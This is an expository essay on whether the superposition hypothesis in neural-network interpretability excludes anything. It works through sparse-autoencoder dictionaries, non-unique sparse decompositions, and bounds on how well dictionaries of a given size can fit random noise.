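# Does the superposition hypothesis say anything? Non-unique sparse decompositions and the triviality objection

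## What does the superposition hypothesis say about a network's activations?

According to the superposition hypothesis, a neural network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, by giving each feature a direction and using only a few features at a time. The hypothesis comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal workings. Researchers use it to explain why single neurons are so often hard to interpret, and it is the main reason they search for features with sparse autoencoders. The triviality objection is that the hypothesis excludes nothing, because anyone can rewrite any set of activations as sparse combinations of many directions. Whether that is a good objection depends a lot on exactly what the hypothesis means.

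### Features as directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. That list is the layer's activation vector for the input, and n is its length. In many layers, each of the n numbers is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

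Researchers usually call the recognisable thing a "feature", but nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the word. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but then "cat plus car" would count just as much as "cat", when it looks more like a mixture of two features. The second counts any property that humans understand, which would leave out whatever a network discovers that people haven't. The third counts any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, which they admitted is slightly circular.

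The hypothesis also requires features to be directions. An activation vector is a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the n numbers. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". When several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Elhage and colleagues said that this picture "isn't a trivial claim", since it isn't obvious what structure a network's representations should have. Their caveat, which matters a good deal for the triviality objection, was that whether a representation is linear in this sense depends on what one counts as the features.

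### One equation, many codes

In symbols, the picture is

x = Aa.

Here x is the activation vector and A is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Each column is a direction, called an atom, and the m atoms make up a dictionary. The list a, called the code for x, has one coefficient per atom. Its support is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients, and a code with at most k nonzero coefficients is k-sparse. For real activations, the equation holds only approximately.

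If no atom is a combination of the others, which requires m to be at most n, each x has at most one code. Superposition needs an overcomplete dictionary, one with m greater than n, and there the trouble starts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small case with n = 2 and m = 3. Three atoms of length 1 lie in a plane at 120° to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

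These three add up to zero, so A sends the code (1, 1, 1) to the zero vector. Adding the same number to all three coefficients of a code for x therefore gives another code for x. For example, (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (0, −1, −1) are all codes for d₁, and there are infinitely many others.

*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) gives the general rule that all the codes for x can be found by taking any one of them and adding each vector in the null space of A, which is the set of codes that A sends to zero. The null space has at least m − n dimensions. For the 512-neuron layer that Bricken and colleagues studied and the 4,096-atom dictionary they examined most closely, the codes for every activation vector can vary along at least 3,584 dimensions, so the equation alone does almost nothing to determine which code is right.

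Sparsity has to determine which code is selected. Among all the codes for d₁, only (1, 0, 0) has a single nonzero coefficient, so choosing the sparsest code selects it. This rule doesn't always work. The vector 2d₁ + d₂ has the code (2, 1, 0), but subtracting 1 from every coefficient gives (1, 0, −1), and subtracting 2 gives (0, −1, −2). All three have two nonzero coefficients, and no code has fewer. (If coefficients can't be negative, only the first of the three is allowed.) The conditions under which the sparsest code is unique depend on the atoms and on k. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* (2010) lists three requirements for sparse solutions to be useful. The first is uniqueness, and the others are that a practical algorithm can find the solution and that a little noise doesn't change it completely.

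Sparsity also affects whether the vector retains the information. Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1, so that x = d₁. The dot products of x with the three atoms are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns these into (1, 0, 0). As long as only one feature is active at a time, with a positive strength, the two numbers in x encode the strengths of all three features without error. But if all three features are equally active, x is the zero vector, just as it is when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

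### The hypothesis in 2022

The idea was already in circulation when Elhage and colleagues published what became its standard statement in September 2022. In their version, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them almost-orthogonal directions, and so noisily simulates a larger, sparser network. An n-dimensional space has room for only n exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. Because nearly orthogonal directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like slight activity in others, which is called interference. The benefit of representing more features can outweigh this interference if features are rarely active together and a nonlinearity such as a ReLU filters out small amounts of noise.

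"Toy Models of Superposition" supports the hypothesis with experiments on networks small enough to inspect completely. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. Each synthetic feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. When every feature was always active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. So superposition happens, at least in toy networks, and it depends on sparsity roughly as the hypothesis predicts.

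Elhage and colleagues also offered a formal criterion. In the notation used here, a linear representation exhibits superposition if the matrix AᵀA has no inverse. This test works well when the columns of A are the features of a toy network. But AᵀA is an m by m matrix of rank at most n, so it never has an inverse when m is greater than n. Anyone who chooses the dictionary can therefore satisfy the criterion by choosing one with more than n columns.

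### A more exact definition

The 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues uses a stricter definition, which it takes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- Interference: the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other, so that their dot product isn't zero.
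- Recoverability: a single decoder, which takes x and returns an estimate of every feature's value, achieves R² of at least 1 − ε on each feature in the set.

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the decoder's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A decoder that reads the feature perfectly scores 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average scores 0. The researcher has to state the tolerance ε.

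The number of features that can be recovered also depends on the decoder, as a small example in the survey shows. Let two features share a single number, x = a₁ − a₂, where each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A decoder that returns ReLU(x) for the first feature and ReLU(−x) for the second errs only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Each feature has variance p(1 − p), so R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however rare the features are. With a tolerance of 0.05, the ReLU decoder recovers both features from this one dimension, while the linear decoder recovers neither.

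Unlike the 2022 picture, this definition doesn't involve polysemantic neurons or near-orthogonality. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and we rotate both directions by 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and nothing is in superposition. Directions also don't need to be nearly orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that tend to occur together could end up with overlapping directions, and this interference helped with reconstruction instead of being noise that the network had to filter out. For example, "December" contributed to the reconstruction of "Christmas".

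A set of features can meet the two conditions even when there are no more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues therefore separately count how many features a decoder can read per dimension. Most people use "superposition" to mean only cases where this number is above 1.

They also point out that the definition assumes the feature directions are already specified. This is true in a toy network, where the experimenter made the features and can read their directions off the weights, but in a trained language model someone has to propose the directions first.

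### The existence claim and the feature claim

That gap leaves room for two quite different claims about a trained network, and the word "superposition" gets used for both.

The existence claim is that the activations have a sparse overcomplete decomposition, meaning there is a dictionary A with more than n atoms such that each of the N activation vectors x in the data set is approximately Aa for some sparse code a. The feature claim is that the atoms of one such decomposition are the variables the network represents. One could check the existence claim without knowing where the N vectors came from, but the feature claim is about the network that produced them.

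The existence claim can be true while the feature claim is false. Suppose an engineer builds a network with a layer of two neurons. The first outputs 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, the second does the same for cars, and later layers use the two outputs separately. The possible activation vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A dictionary of three atoms, pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), gives each of these vectors an exact code with at most one nonzero coefficient. With only the first two atoms, pictures that contain both a cat and a car would need two. The existence claim therefore holds, with three atoms in two dimensions, but the feature claim is false for this dictionary because the engineer built in only two variables.

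The stricter definition doesn't rule out the mistake. If the three features are "cat alone", "car alone" and "cat and car together", each atom overlaps with another, and a decoder can read all three values perfectly because the four possible vectors are all different. More generally, if any decoder is allowed, codes calculated from activations are always recoverable, because the procedure that calculated them is itself a decoder. The recoverability condition can rule something out only when the feature values come from somewhere else, such as the recipe for a toy data set or a property of the text ("is written in French") that the researcher fixed in advance.

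There is no such recipe for real models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition is hard to study in them because researchers have no ground truth for what the features are. A year later, Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no firm position, but they thought that finding similar features in different models was some evidence for the first view.

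The decompositions they were asking about came from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, which is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sparse codes. Its encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each entry and applies a ReLU, which gives the code a. Its decoder multiplies a by the dictionary A and adds a fixed offset, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both halves to minimise the average of

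‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This sum replaces a count of the nonzero coefficients, which is hard to minimize by gradient descent because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Designers usually fix the length of the atoms at 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms to compensate. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest coefficients.

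The two terms of this loss measure fit and sparsity, so a low value is evidence for the existence claim. Neither term depends on what the rest of the network does with x. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because they could use an atom's effects on the model's output as a separate check. But it also lets the loss favour the wrong dictionary in cases like the cat and the car. Shi and colleagues note that a single atom for a combination of two properties needs fewer active coefficients than a separate atom for each. They link this to a documented fault in SAEs, where an atom for a general property stays inactive because a more specific one has taken its place.

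Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. They point out that polysemantic neurons can have other causes and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition. They advise presenting an SAE's atoms as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, since other dictionaries may reconstruct the activations equally well with different features.

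## How can any set of activations be rewritten as a sparse combination of directions?

The triviality objection targets the claim that a sparse decomposition exists. Simple methods can produce a sparse overcomplete decomposition of any finite set of activation vectors. Most require absurdly large dictionaries, but one needs a dictionary fairly close in size to those researchers train.

### The argument

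Written out in full, the objection runs:

1. Every finite set of activation vectors has a sparse overcomplete decomposition.
2. The superposition hypothesis says only that a network's activations have such a decomposition.
3. A claim that is true of every set of activation vectors excludes nothing.
4. Therefore the superposition hypothesis excludes nothing.

Premise 1 is mathematically true, but it doesn't limit the number of atoms or the number of nonzero coefficients. With tight enough limits on both, and on the error, many activation sets have no such decomposition, so one reply is that the hypothesis should include limits. Jake Mendel's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024) argues that the exact placement of the atoms has structure that superposition doesn't explain. A footnote makes a point similar to this reply, that the better SAEs get at reconstruction,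 sparsity and dictionary size, the fewer rival theories of the activations can explain their success.

The conclusion doesn't follow without premise 2, which is easy to leave out. But it is doubtful that premise 2 describes what people actually claim. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* splits the hypothesis into the subclaims that features correspond to directions and that there are more features than dimensions. Both are about features, so on this reading the hypothesis is the feature claim and premise 2 is false. Anyone who replies this way must then say which dictionary contains the features. Theorems about when the data determine a single dictionary could help, as could experiments on how a network uses the dictionary's atoms.

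Premise 3 is close to a truism. One can accept the argument but deny that it matters much, because a property can be universal and still come in degrees. Every list of numbers has an average, but it's often worth knowing the average. Similarly, activations from a trained network might need far fewer atoms than activations from a random one, and that would be a real finding even though both have sparse decompositions.

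### Who has said what

None of the writers who come closest to the objection states all of it. *Decomposing Activations into Features*, a survey by Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), contains an early version of one part. They observed that one can typically write any activation vector as a combination of n arbitrarily chosen features, which leaves too many possible decompositions. To narrow them down, they proposed looking for a set of features that makes every activation vector sparse. Later in the survey, they describe the same kind of strategy as a search for features with "a surprising property". According to premise 1, sparsity isn't surprising unless something limits the dictionary.

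Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) came closer to premise 1 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on GPT-4 activations and measured how reconstruction improves as the number of atoms and the number of active coefficients grow. In a footnote, they warned that improvement on these measures isn't always good. An infinitely wide SAE with one active atom per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by placing atoms densely throughout the space, but it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

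Two months later, Lewis Smith (2024) cited this point in a broader criticism of the field, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity. The essay criticizes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions, which Smith found "frequently stated quite vaguely". It separates a weak version, in which networks represent some or many of the features they use as atoms, from a strong version, in which they represent all or nearly all of them that way. Smith thought the weak version had good evidence behind it and the strong version was probably false.

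The distinction bears on triviality because the weak version is so hard to refute. It claims only that many features are directions, so finding one that isn't doesn't contradict it. The strong version rules out more. Smith gives the example of a chess program that prefers one move to another because a search 200 moves deep favoured it. Such a program may not represent the reason for its choice anywhere, and a network that worked this way would count against the strong version.

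Smith did not press the triviality objection against superposition, which the essay calls "a relatively uncomplicated hypothesis" before moving on. What it takes from Gao and colleagues is that very wide SAEs are uninteresting, "as you could simply learn an atom corresponding to each datapoint". (This isn't quite what their footnote describes, since atoms spread densely through the whole space don't depend on the data.)

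Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) argued in *Interpretability as Compression* that if researchers hold the reconstruction error fixed and ask only for more sparsity, they'll be pushed towards ever wider dictionaries, until each input has its own atom. Mendel left open the general question of which structures in activation space are compatible with every activation vector being sparse in some overcomplete dictionary. If the dictionary is unrestricted, it follows from premise 1 that all of them are.

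Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues made the same kind of criticism of a prize-winning account of how language models arrange concepts geometrically. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they argued that randomness could produce similar results. Their criticism is easier to check than the general one about superposition because it targets a specific experimental finding.

### One atom for each activation vector

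The simplest construction proves premise 1 in a few lines. Take N activation vectors x₁, …, x_N, none of them zero, and turn each into an atom by dividing it by its own length:

dᵢ = xᵢ / ‖xᵢ‖.

Then xᵢ = ‖xᵢ‖dᵢ. The code for xᵢ has a single nonzero coefficient, equal to the length of xᵢ, and the reconstruction is exact. So m = N and k = 1. If N is greater than n and no two vectors point the same way, the dictionary is overcomplete. (If N is smaller, add some spare atoms that no code uses.)

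An SAE can compute these codes if its encoder takes the dot product of x with every atom and keeps only the largest coefficient. For x = xᵢ, the dot product with dᵢ is ‖xᵢ‖, and the dot product with any atom that points in a different direction is smaller, so the SAE keeps the right atom with the right coefficient. Given a vector from outside the data set, the SAE picks the atom at the smallest angle to it. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare such extremely sparse solutions to nearest-neighbour methods, which handle a new case by looking up the most similar stored one.

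They also saw this tendency in actual training. They trained SAEs of various widths on images of handwritten digits and compared the ones that reached the same reconstruction error. In the widest and sparsest SAEs, the atoms looked like complete digits from the data set. The narrow ones had atoms for small fragments of digits, and those in between had atoms that looked like pen strokes several digits could share. These dictionaries fit equally well, but only the one made of strokes looks much like an analysis of how digits are put together.

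For language models, a dictionary with one atom per activation vector would be enormous. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million atoms, on 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token gives one activation vector, so such a dictionary would need up to 2,500 times as many atoms.

It's less obvious how to charge for that size. Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits needed to send someone the code for one activation vector, which they bound by

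k(B + log₂ m).

Here B is the number of bits per coefficient, and log₂ m is the number of bits needed to identify its atom. With B = 7, they work out three cases for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 768-dimensional activations. An SAE with 25,000 atoms, 65 of them active, takes 1,405 bits per vector, while sending the 768 numbers directly takes 5,376. They report 13,993 bits for a dictionary with an atom for every possible sequence of 128 tokens.

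The last figure, 13,993 bits, appears to be a slip. It is 7 × 1,999, where 1,999 is the approximate value of log₂ m, but the formula adds these terms, giving 2,006 bits. The SAE still takes the fewest bits of the three, although the giant dictionary now takes fewer than sending the raw numbers. The objector can shorten the codes further, because a real data set contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. For 40 billion vectors, log₂ m is about 35, so each code takes about 42 bits, far fewer than the SAE's 1,405. Memorisation is inefficient because the dictionary itself must also be sent, and the formula leaves out those bits.

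### Cluster centres and nets

Many activation vectors are nearly the same, so they don't each need their own atom. We can group vectors that point in similar directions and use each group's average direction as an atom. Each vector's code then has one nonzero coefficient, for its group's atom, and the error depends on how spread out the groups are.

Clusters like these needn't correspond to anything the network treats as a unit. Mendel imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences matches how different their meanings are. A sentence about blue boats will be near other sentences about boats and other sentences about blue things. Any good space of meanings would have these clusters, because the world contains a lot of boats and blue things. A method that finds clusters will therefore succeed there, regardless of how the space is best described.

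A more extreme version ignores the data and covers every direction, much as in Gao and colleagues' footnote. Its atoms form an ε-net, a set of unit vectors such that every unit vector is within distance ε of at least one of them. To encode x, we find the atom d nearest to the direction of x and use ‖x‖d as the reconstruction. The error is at most ε‖x‖, so with ε = 0.1 it is at most a tenth of the vector's length.

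A standard argument gives an upper limit on how many atoms this takes. Keep adding unit vectors to the net for as long as each new one is at least ε away from all the others. When there is no room for another, every unit vector must be within ε of the net. Now draw a ball of radius ε/2 around each atom. These balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2 around the origin. Comparing volumes in n dimensions gives m(ε/2)ⁿ ≤ (1 + ε/2)ⁿ, and so

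m ≤ (1 + 2/ε)ⁿ.

A single atom can reproduce x to within ε‖x‖ only if the sine of the angle between them is at most ε. The directions of x that one atom can cover therefore make up at most a fraction εⁿ⁻¹ of the sphere, even if coefficients can be negative, so covering the whole sphere with k = 1 takes at least (1/ε)ⁿ⁻¹ atoms.

In the plane, 32 atoms evenly spaced around the circle are enough to keep the error within 0.1. For a layer with 512 neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues studied, the same accuracy requires at least 10⁵¹¹ atoms, far more than any real dictionary could contain.

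Activations don't fill the space evenly, though, and a net only has to cover the part where they lie. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, describe a one-dimensional curve that winds through ten dimensions. Covering every direction in ten dimensions takes at least a billion atoms when ε = 0.1, but in their example an SAE with 500 atoms approximates the curve well. Each atom covers a short segment, and only a few are active at a time. Chughtai and Bushnaq report finding such a set of atoms in the smallest version of GPT-2, where the curve records each token's position in the text.

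Their worry is that the network may divide the same curve differently, perhaps using 100 directions that are close together where later layers need precision and farther apart elsewhere. Both dictionaries describe the activations sparsely, but most of their atoms don't match. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied how such curves and surfaces affect SAEs of increasing width. (A feature manifold is a feature that needs several dimensions instead of a single direction.) In one regime of their model, SAEs learn far fewer features than they have atoms. Their discussion of whether SAEs trained on real networks are in that regime is only preliminary.

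### Nets with more than one active atom

So far every code has had a single nonzero coefficient, which is a stricter limit than the objection requires. Real SAEs often have dozens of active atoms per input, and allowing that many makes the nets far smaller.

Cut the n numbers of x into k blocks of equal size, and build a separate net for each block. An atom for a given block has zeros everywhere else. The code for x uses one atom from each block, so it has at most k nonzero coefficients. If each block's error is at most ε times the length of that block, the total error is at most ε‖x‖. The blocks have only n/k dimensions each, so the number of atoms that suffices is

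m = k(1 + 2/ε)ⁿᐟᵏ.

If n = 512 and k = 64, each block is 8 numbers long. With ε = 0.5, a net for one block needs at most 5⁸ = 390,625 atoms, so all 64 blocks need at most 25 million. This dictionary reproduces at least 75% of the squared length of every vector in the 512-dimensional space, including pure noise, with at most 64 atoms active, or one for every eight dimensions. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE had 16 million atoms. So premise 1 doesn't require an unrealistically large dictionary, at least if one tolerates large errors.

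Real SAEs do much better. The GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 atoms explains 93% of the variance in the activations with about as many atoms active. It fits much better with a thousandth of the atoms, even though the space has more dimensions. That suggests the activations have some structure that the SAE exploits, but it leaves open how small and accurate a dictionary must be before its fit means anything.

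At the other extreme, where k = n, each block is a single number. A dictionary of 2n atoms, one positive and one negative per block, can then encode every vector exactly. This dictionary is overcomplete, but the codes aren't sparse. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active atoms approaches the number of dimensions.

### Merging atoms that fire together

Nets don't require any structure in the data. The remaining construction starts with data built from features and produces a different dictionary that is sparser than the true one.

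The case of the cat and the car, where a third atom for "both" lowered the number of active coefficients, is the smallest example. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the general rule for two on-off features A and B. Suppose they are present with probabilities p_A and p_B, and both at once with probability p_AB. With one atom for each feature, the average number of active atoms is p_A + p_B. Adding an atom for the sum of the two directions, and using it whenever both are present, lowers the average to

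p_A + p_B − p_AB.

The reconstruction is the same as before. So if A and B ever occur together, merging makes the codes sparser.

The effect is much larger with more features. Suppose a layer has 100 on-off features, each with its own atom, and exactly 4 are active on every input. Each activation vector is a sum of four atoms, such as d₃ + d₁₇ + d₄₂ + d₈₈. To keep the arithmetic simple, let n = 100 and let the atoms be at right angles, so that each feature has its own dimension and there is no superposition.

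We can now replace the 100 atoms with one atom for each pair of features, pointing along the sum of the two directions. There are 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. The vector above is (d₃ + d₁₇) + (d₄₂ + d₈₈), so two pair atoms reproduce it exactly. We can also use one atom for each set of four features. There are 3,921,225 such sets, and each activation vector then needs only one atom. Merging has now produced the dictionary with one atom per activation vector, because the layer can produce only that many different vectors.

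| Dictionary | Atoms | Active atoms per input | Sum of coefficients | Error if strengths vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 100 | 4 | 4.00 | 0% |
| Pairs | 4,950 | 2 | 2.83 | 5% |
| Sets of four | 3,921,225 | 1 | 2.00 | 19% |

The usual SAE penalty penalizes the sum of coefficients, with every atom rescaled to length 1, and this sum falls as the atoms merge. All three dictionaries fit the activations exactly, so an SAE with enough atoms would get a lower loss from either merged dictionary than from the true one. Both merged dictionaries are also heavily overcomplete, so a researcher who found the 4,950 pair atoms in this 100-dimensional layer might report massive superposition in a network that has none. The same merging works if the 100 features are represented in 50 dimensions, though the researcher would then be right that there is some superposition.

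The last column shows where merging fails. Suppose each active feature has a strength drawn at random between 0 and 1, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, instead of a strength of 1. The true dictionary still fits exactly, because its four coefficients can take any values. But an atom for a set of four features fixes the proportions between their strengths, so even its best multiple misses 3/16 of the average squared length, or about 19%. Atoms for pairs do better, with an error of 5% if we always split the four features into the best two pairs.

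More atoms can reduce this error, but getting it down to a tenth of the vector's length with one active atom takes at least 125 atoms for each set of four features, to cover the different proportions. One atom per activation vector still works for any finite data set, but the dictionary keeps growing as data are added, because nearly every new input brings a new direction when strengths vary continuously. On-off features can produce at most 3,921,225 different vectors, which limits the dictionary's size.

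A merged dictionary can be as small as the true one. It is larger in Smith's example, where a network represents coloured shapes with three atoms for colours and three for shapes, and a wide SAE could instead learn nine atoms, one per combination. But in Chughtai and Bushnaq's example, which has two colours and two shapes, both dictionaries have four atoms. The separate dictionary (blue, red, square, circle) uses two atoms for each coloured shape, while the merged one (blue square, red square, blue circle, red circle) uses only one. Here a limit on size doesn't help, and sparsity favours the wrong dictionary. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that one has to look at how later layers use the activations, which is a different test from how well a dictionary fits them.

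### That a decomposition exists, and that many do

People tend to conflate two objections. The first is that a sparse decomposition always exists, so finding one isn't evidence of anything. The second is that many decompositions fit equally well, so finding one doesn't show that it's the right one. Only the first objection is premise 1, and either can be correct when the other is wrong.

We can fit the earlier layer with 100 on-off features using a dictionary of exactly 3,921,225 atoms, with one active per input. Each activation vector must then lie along an atom. Since no two vectors point the same way, each needs its own atom, and none are left over. Anyone who fits such a dictionary exactly therefore gets the same atoms, up to order and scale, even though the dictionary just lists the data.

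An example of the opposite case is a set of 600 features in 512 dimensions that always occur in the same 300 pairs. Each input activates one pair, with two strengths that vary independently, so every activation vector lies in one of 300 planes. This is a strong restriction, because no set of 300 planes through the origin could contain more than 600 vectors scattered at random through the space. But any two different directions within a plane can serve as its atoms, and every vector will still have at most two nonzero coefficients. The existence of the decomposition is therefore informative here, although there are infinitely many versions of it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the general point that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

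Much of what looks like ambiguity comes from leaving sparsity out. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives the algebra. If x = Aa, then for any invertible m by m matrix M,

x = (AM)(M⁻¹a),

so AM is another dictionary and M⁻¹a is another code, with the same x. There are infinitely many choices of M, but for most of them the new code M⁻¹a has nonzero coefficients nearly everywhere. Requiring a sparse code rules those out, although ties are still possible: with the pair atoms, d₃ + d₁₇ + d₄₂ + d₈₈ splits into two pairs in three ways.

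The two complaints also need different evidence. Shi and colleagues point out that widening a dictionary adds candidate directions without establishing that they are the network's features. To narrow the candidates down, researchers can prove that the data allow only one dictionary, or check whether separate training runs agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) formalises the second approach by defining an SAE model as nearly identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same atoms and codes, apart from the order and sign of the atoms. Researchers can test this on real activations without assuming anything about how they arose. But agreement alone can't answer the triviality objection, because runs that all memorise the 3,921,225 sets of four would agree perfectly.

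## How small and how accurate must a dictionary be before its fit means anything?

The objector's dictionaries work because nothing limits the number of atoms (m), the number active at a time (k) or the error. With all three fixed, the existence claim can be false. For example, no dictionary of 4,096 atoms, with at most 40 active at a time, can exactly reproduce 4,316 or more activation vectors scattered at random in 768 dimensions. Approximate fits are harder to rule out, because one first has to work out how well a dictionary of the same size would fit data with no sparse structure.

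### Counting free numbers

An atom of length 1 in n dimensions has n − 1 free numbers, so m atoms have m(n − 1). Each code adds at most k coefficients, or Nk for the whole data set. The data consist of Nn numbers. If no special relationship holds among those numbers (mathematicians call such data generic), a dictionary can match them all only if it has at least as many free numbers. An exact fit therefore fails when

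N(n − k) > m(n − 1).

This leaves out the choice of atoms for each vector, but there are only finitely many such choices. Once the atoms for every vector are fixed, the data sets that the dictionary and codes can produce form a surface with at most m(n − 1) + Nk dimensions, inside a space with Nn dimensions. If the surface has fewer dimensions than the space, its volume is zero, and so is the total volume of finitely many such surfaces. Random data from a continuous distribution therefore have zero probability of landing on any of them.

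The smallest interesting case has n = 4, m = 5 and k = 2. The five atoms supply 15 free numbers, and the codes for eight vectors supply 16, for a total of 31. Eight vectors in four dimensions contain 32 numbers, so no dictionary of this size can fit eight generic vectors exactly. In the case with 768 dimensions, the atoms supply 4,096 × 767 = 3,141,632 free numbers. Each vector has 728 more numbers than its code, so an exact fit becomes impossible at 4,316 generic vectors, when these extra numbers outnumber the free numbers in the atoms.

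Sitharam, Tarifi and Wang (2014) proved in *An Incidence Geometry approach to Dictionary Learning* that, for N vectors picked uniformly at random from a sphere in n dimensions, a dictionary that reconstructs each vector exactly from at most k atoms needs at least N(n − k)/(n − 1) atoms, with probability 1. When k = 1, the minimum is one atom per vector. Allowing 40 active atoms in 768 dimensions lowers the minimum only to 0.949N, so an exact dictionary for random data can save at most about 5% of the atoms needed to memorise every vector.

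They also worked out when the count is sufficient. If there are as many free numbers as constraints, and no group of atoms has too many vectors assigned to it, then generic data have at least one exact dictionary and at most finitely many, though the atoms may have to be complex. In one of their examples, four atoms in four dimensions fit six vectors, one in the plane of each pair of atoms.

The existence claim does exclude something if the fit has to be exact, but nobody claims an exact fit for real activations.

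### How well can a dictionary fit noise?

A dictionary can represent no vector in a data set exactly and still approximate all of them very closely. *Denoising by Sparse Approximation* (Fletcher, Rangan and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this in the plane with one active atom. Three atoms give three lines, and most vectors are far from all of them. With a hundred atoms, nearly every vector is close to a line, although the lines still have no area.

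One way to remove noise from a signal is to replace the noisy signal with the nearest sparse combination of atoms from a dictionary. This works only if the dictionary fits the signal well and the noise badly. Likewise, a good fit to activations is evidence of structure only if a dictionary of that size would fit noise badly.

To see how badly, take a random vector x that is equally likely to point in any direction (an isotropic vector). Any k atoms span a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the best approximation to x from those atoms is its projection onto that subspace. The projection captures a share of x's squared length that follows a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (n − k)/2. On average the share is only k/n. But the dictionary offers C(m, k) different supports, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms from m, and we get to pick the best one. The chance that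 at least one support captures more than a share t is no larger than the sum of the separate chances:

P(best share > t) ≤ C(m, k) · P(B > t),

where B has the beta distribution above.

When n = 4 and k = 2, the beta distribution is uniform, so a given plane is equally likely to capture any share of a random vector's squared length from 0 to 1. Five atoms make ten pairs, so the chance that the best pair captures more than t is at most 10(1 − t). This bound allows the best pair to capture up to 95% on average. Five atoms can't fit eight random vectors exactly, but a 90% fit to them would mean very little.

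In the larger case a given set of 40 atoms captures about 5% on average, and there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets to choose from. The bound then limits the average share to about 54%, and the chance of getting above 55% is at most 1 in 700. Fletcher and colleagues derived a similar limit from information theory, which is slightly looser but has a convenient formula:

average share ≤ 1 − (1 − k/n) · C(m, k)^(−2/(n−k)) · (k/n)^(k/(n−k)).

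It gives 56%. Both limits hold for every dictionary of the given size, however its atoms are arranged, as long as they are chosen without seeing x. In simulations with one or two active atoms, the errors changed with m and k much as the formula predicts, and random atoms did nearly as well as carefully spaced ones.

| n | m | k | Random vectors that rule out an exact fit | Most of a random vector that k atoms can capture, on average |
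|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 | 95% |
| 768 | 4,096 | 40 | 4,316 | 54% |
| 768 | 25,000 | 65 | 27,276 | 79% |
| 512 | 25,000,000 | 64 | about 28.5 million | 99% |

The third row has the dimensions of the GPT-2 SAE, which explains 93% of the variance in the activations. No dictionary of that size could explain more than 79% of the variance in isotropic noise. With 65 active atoms, a dictionary would need at least 8 million atoms to reach 93% on noise, over 300 times as many as the SAE has. This is much better evidence that the activations have some structure than the comparison with nets was.

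The dictionary in the last row is the same size as the one built from 64 separate nets. That construction guarantees 75%, but the limit is 99%, so even an excellent fit at this size would be weak evidence against noise.

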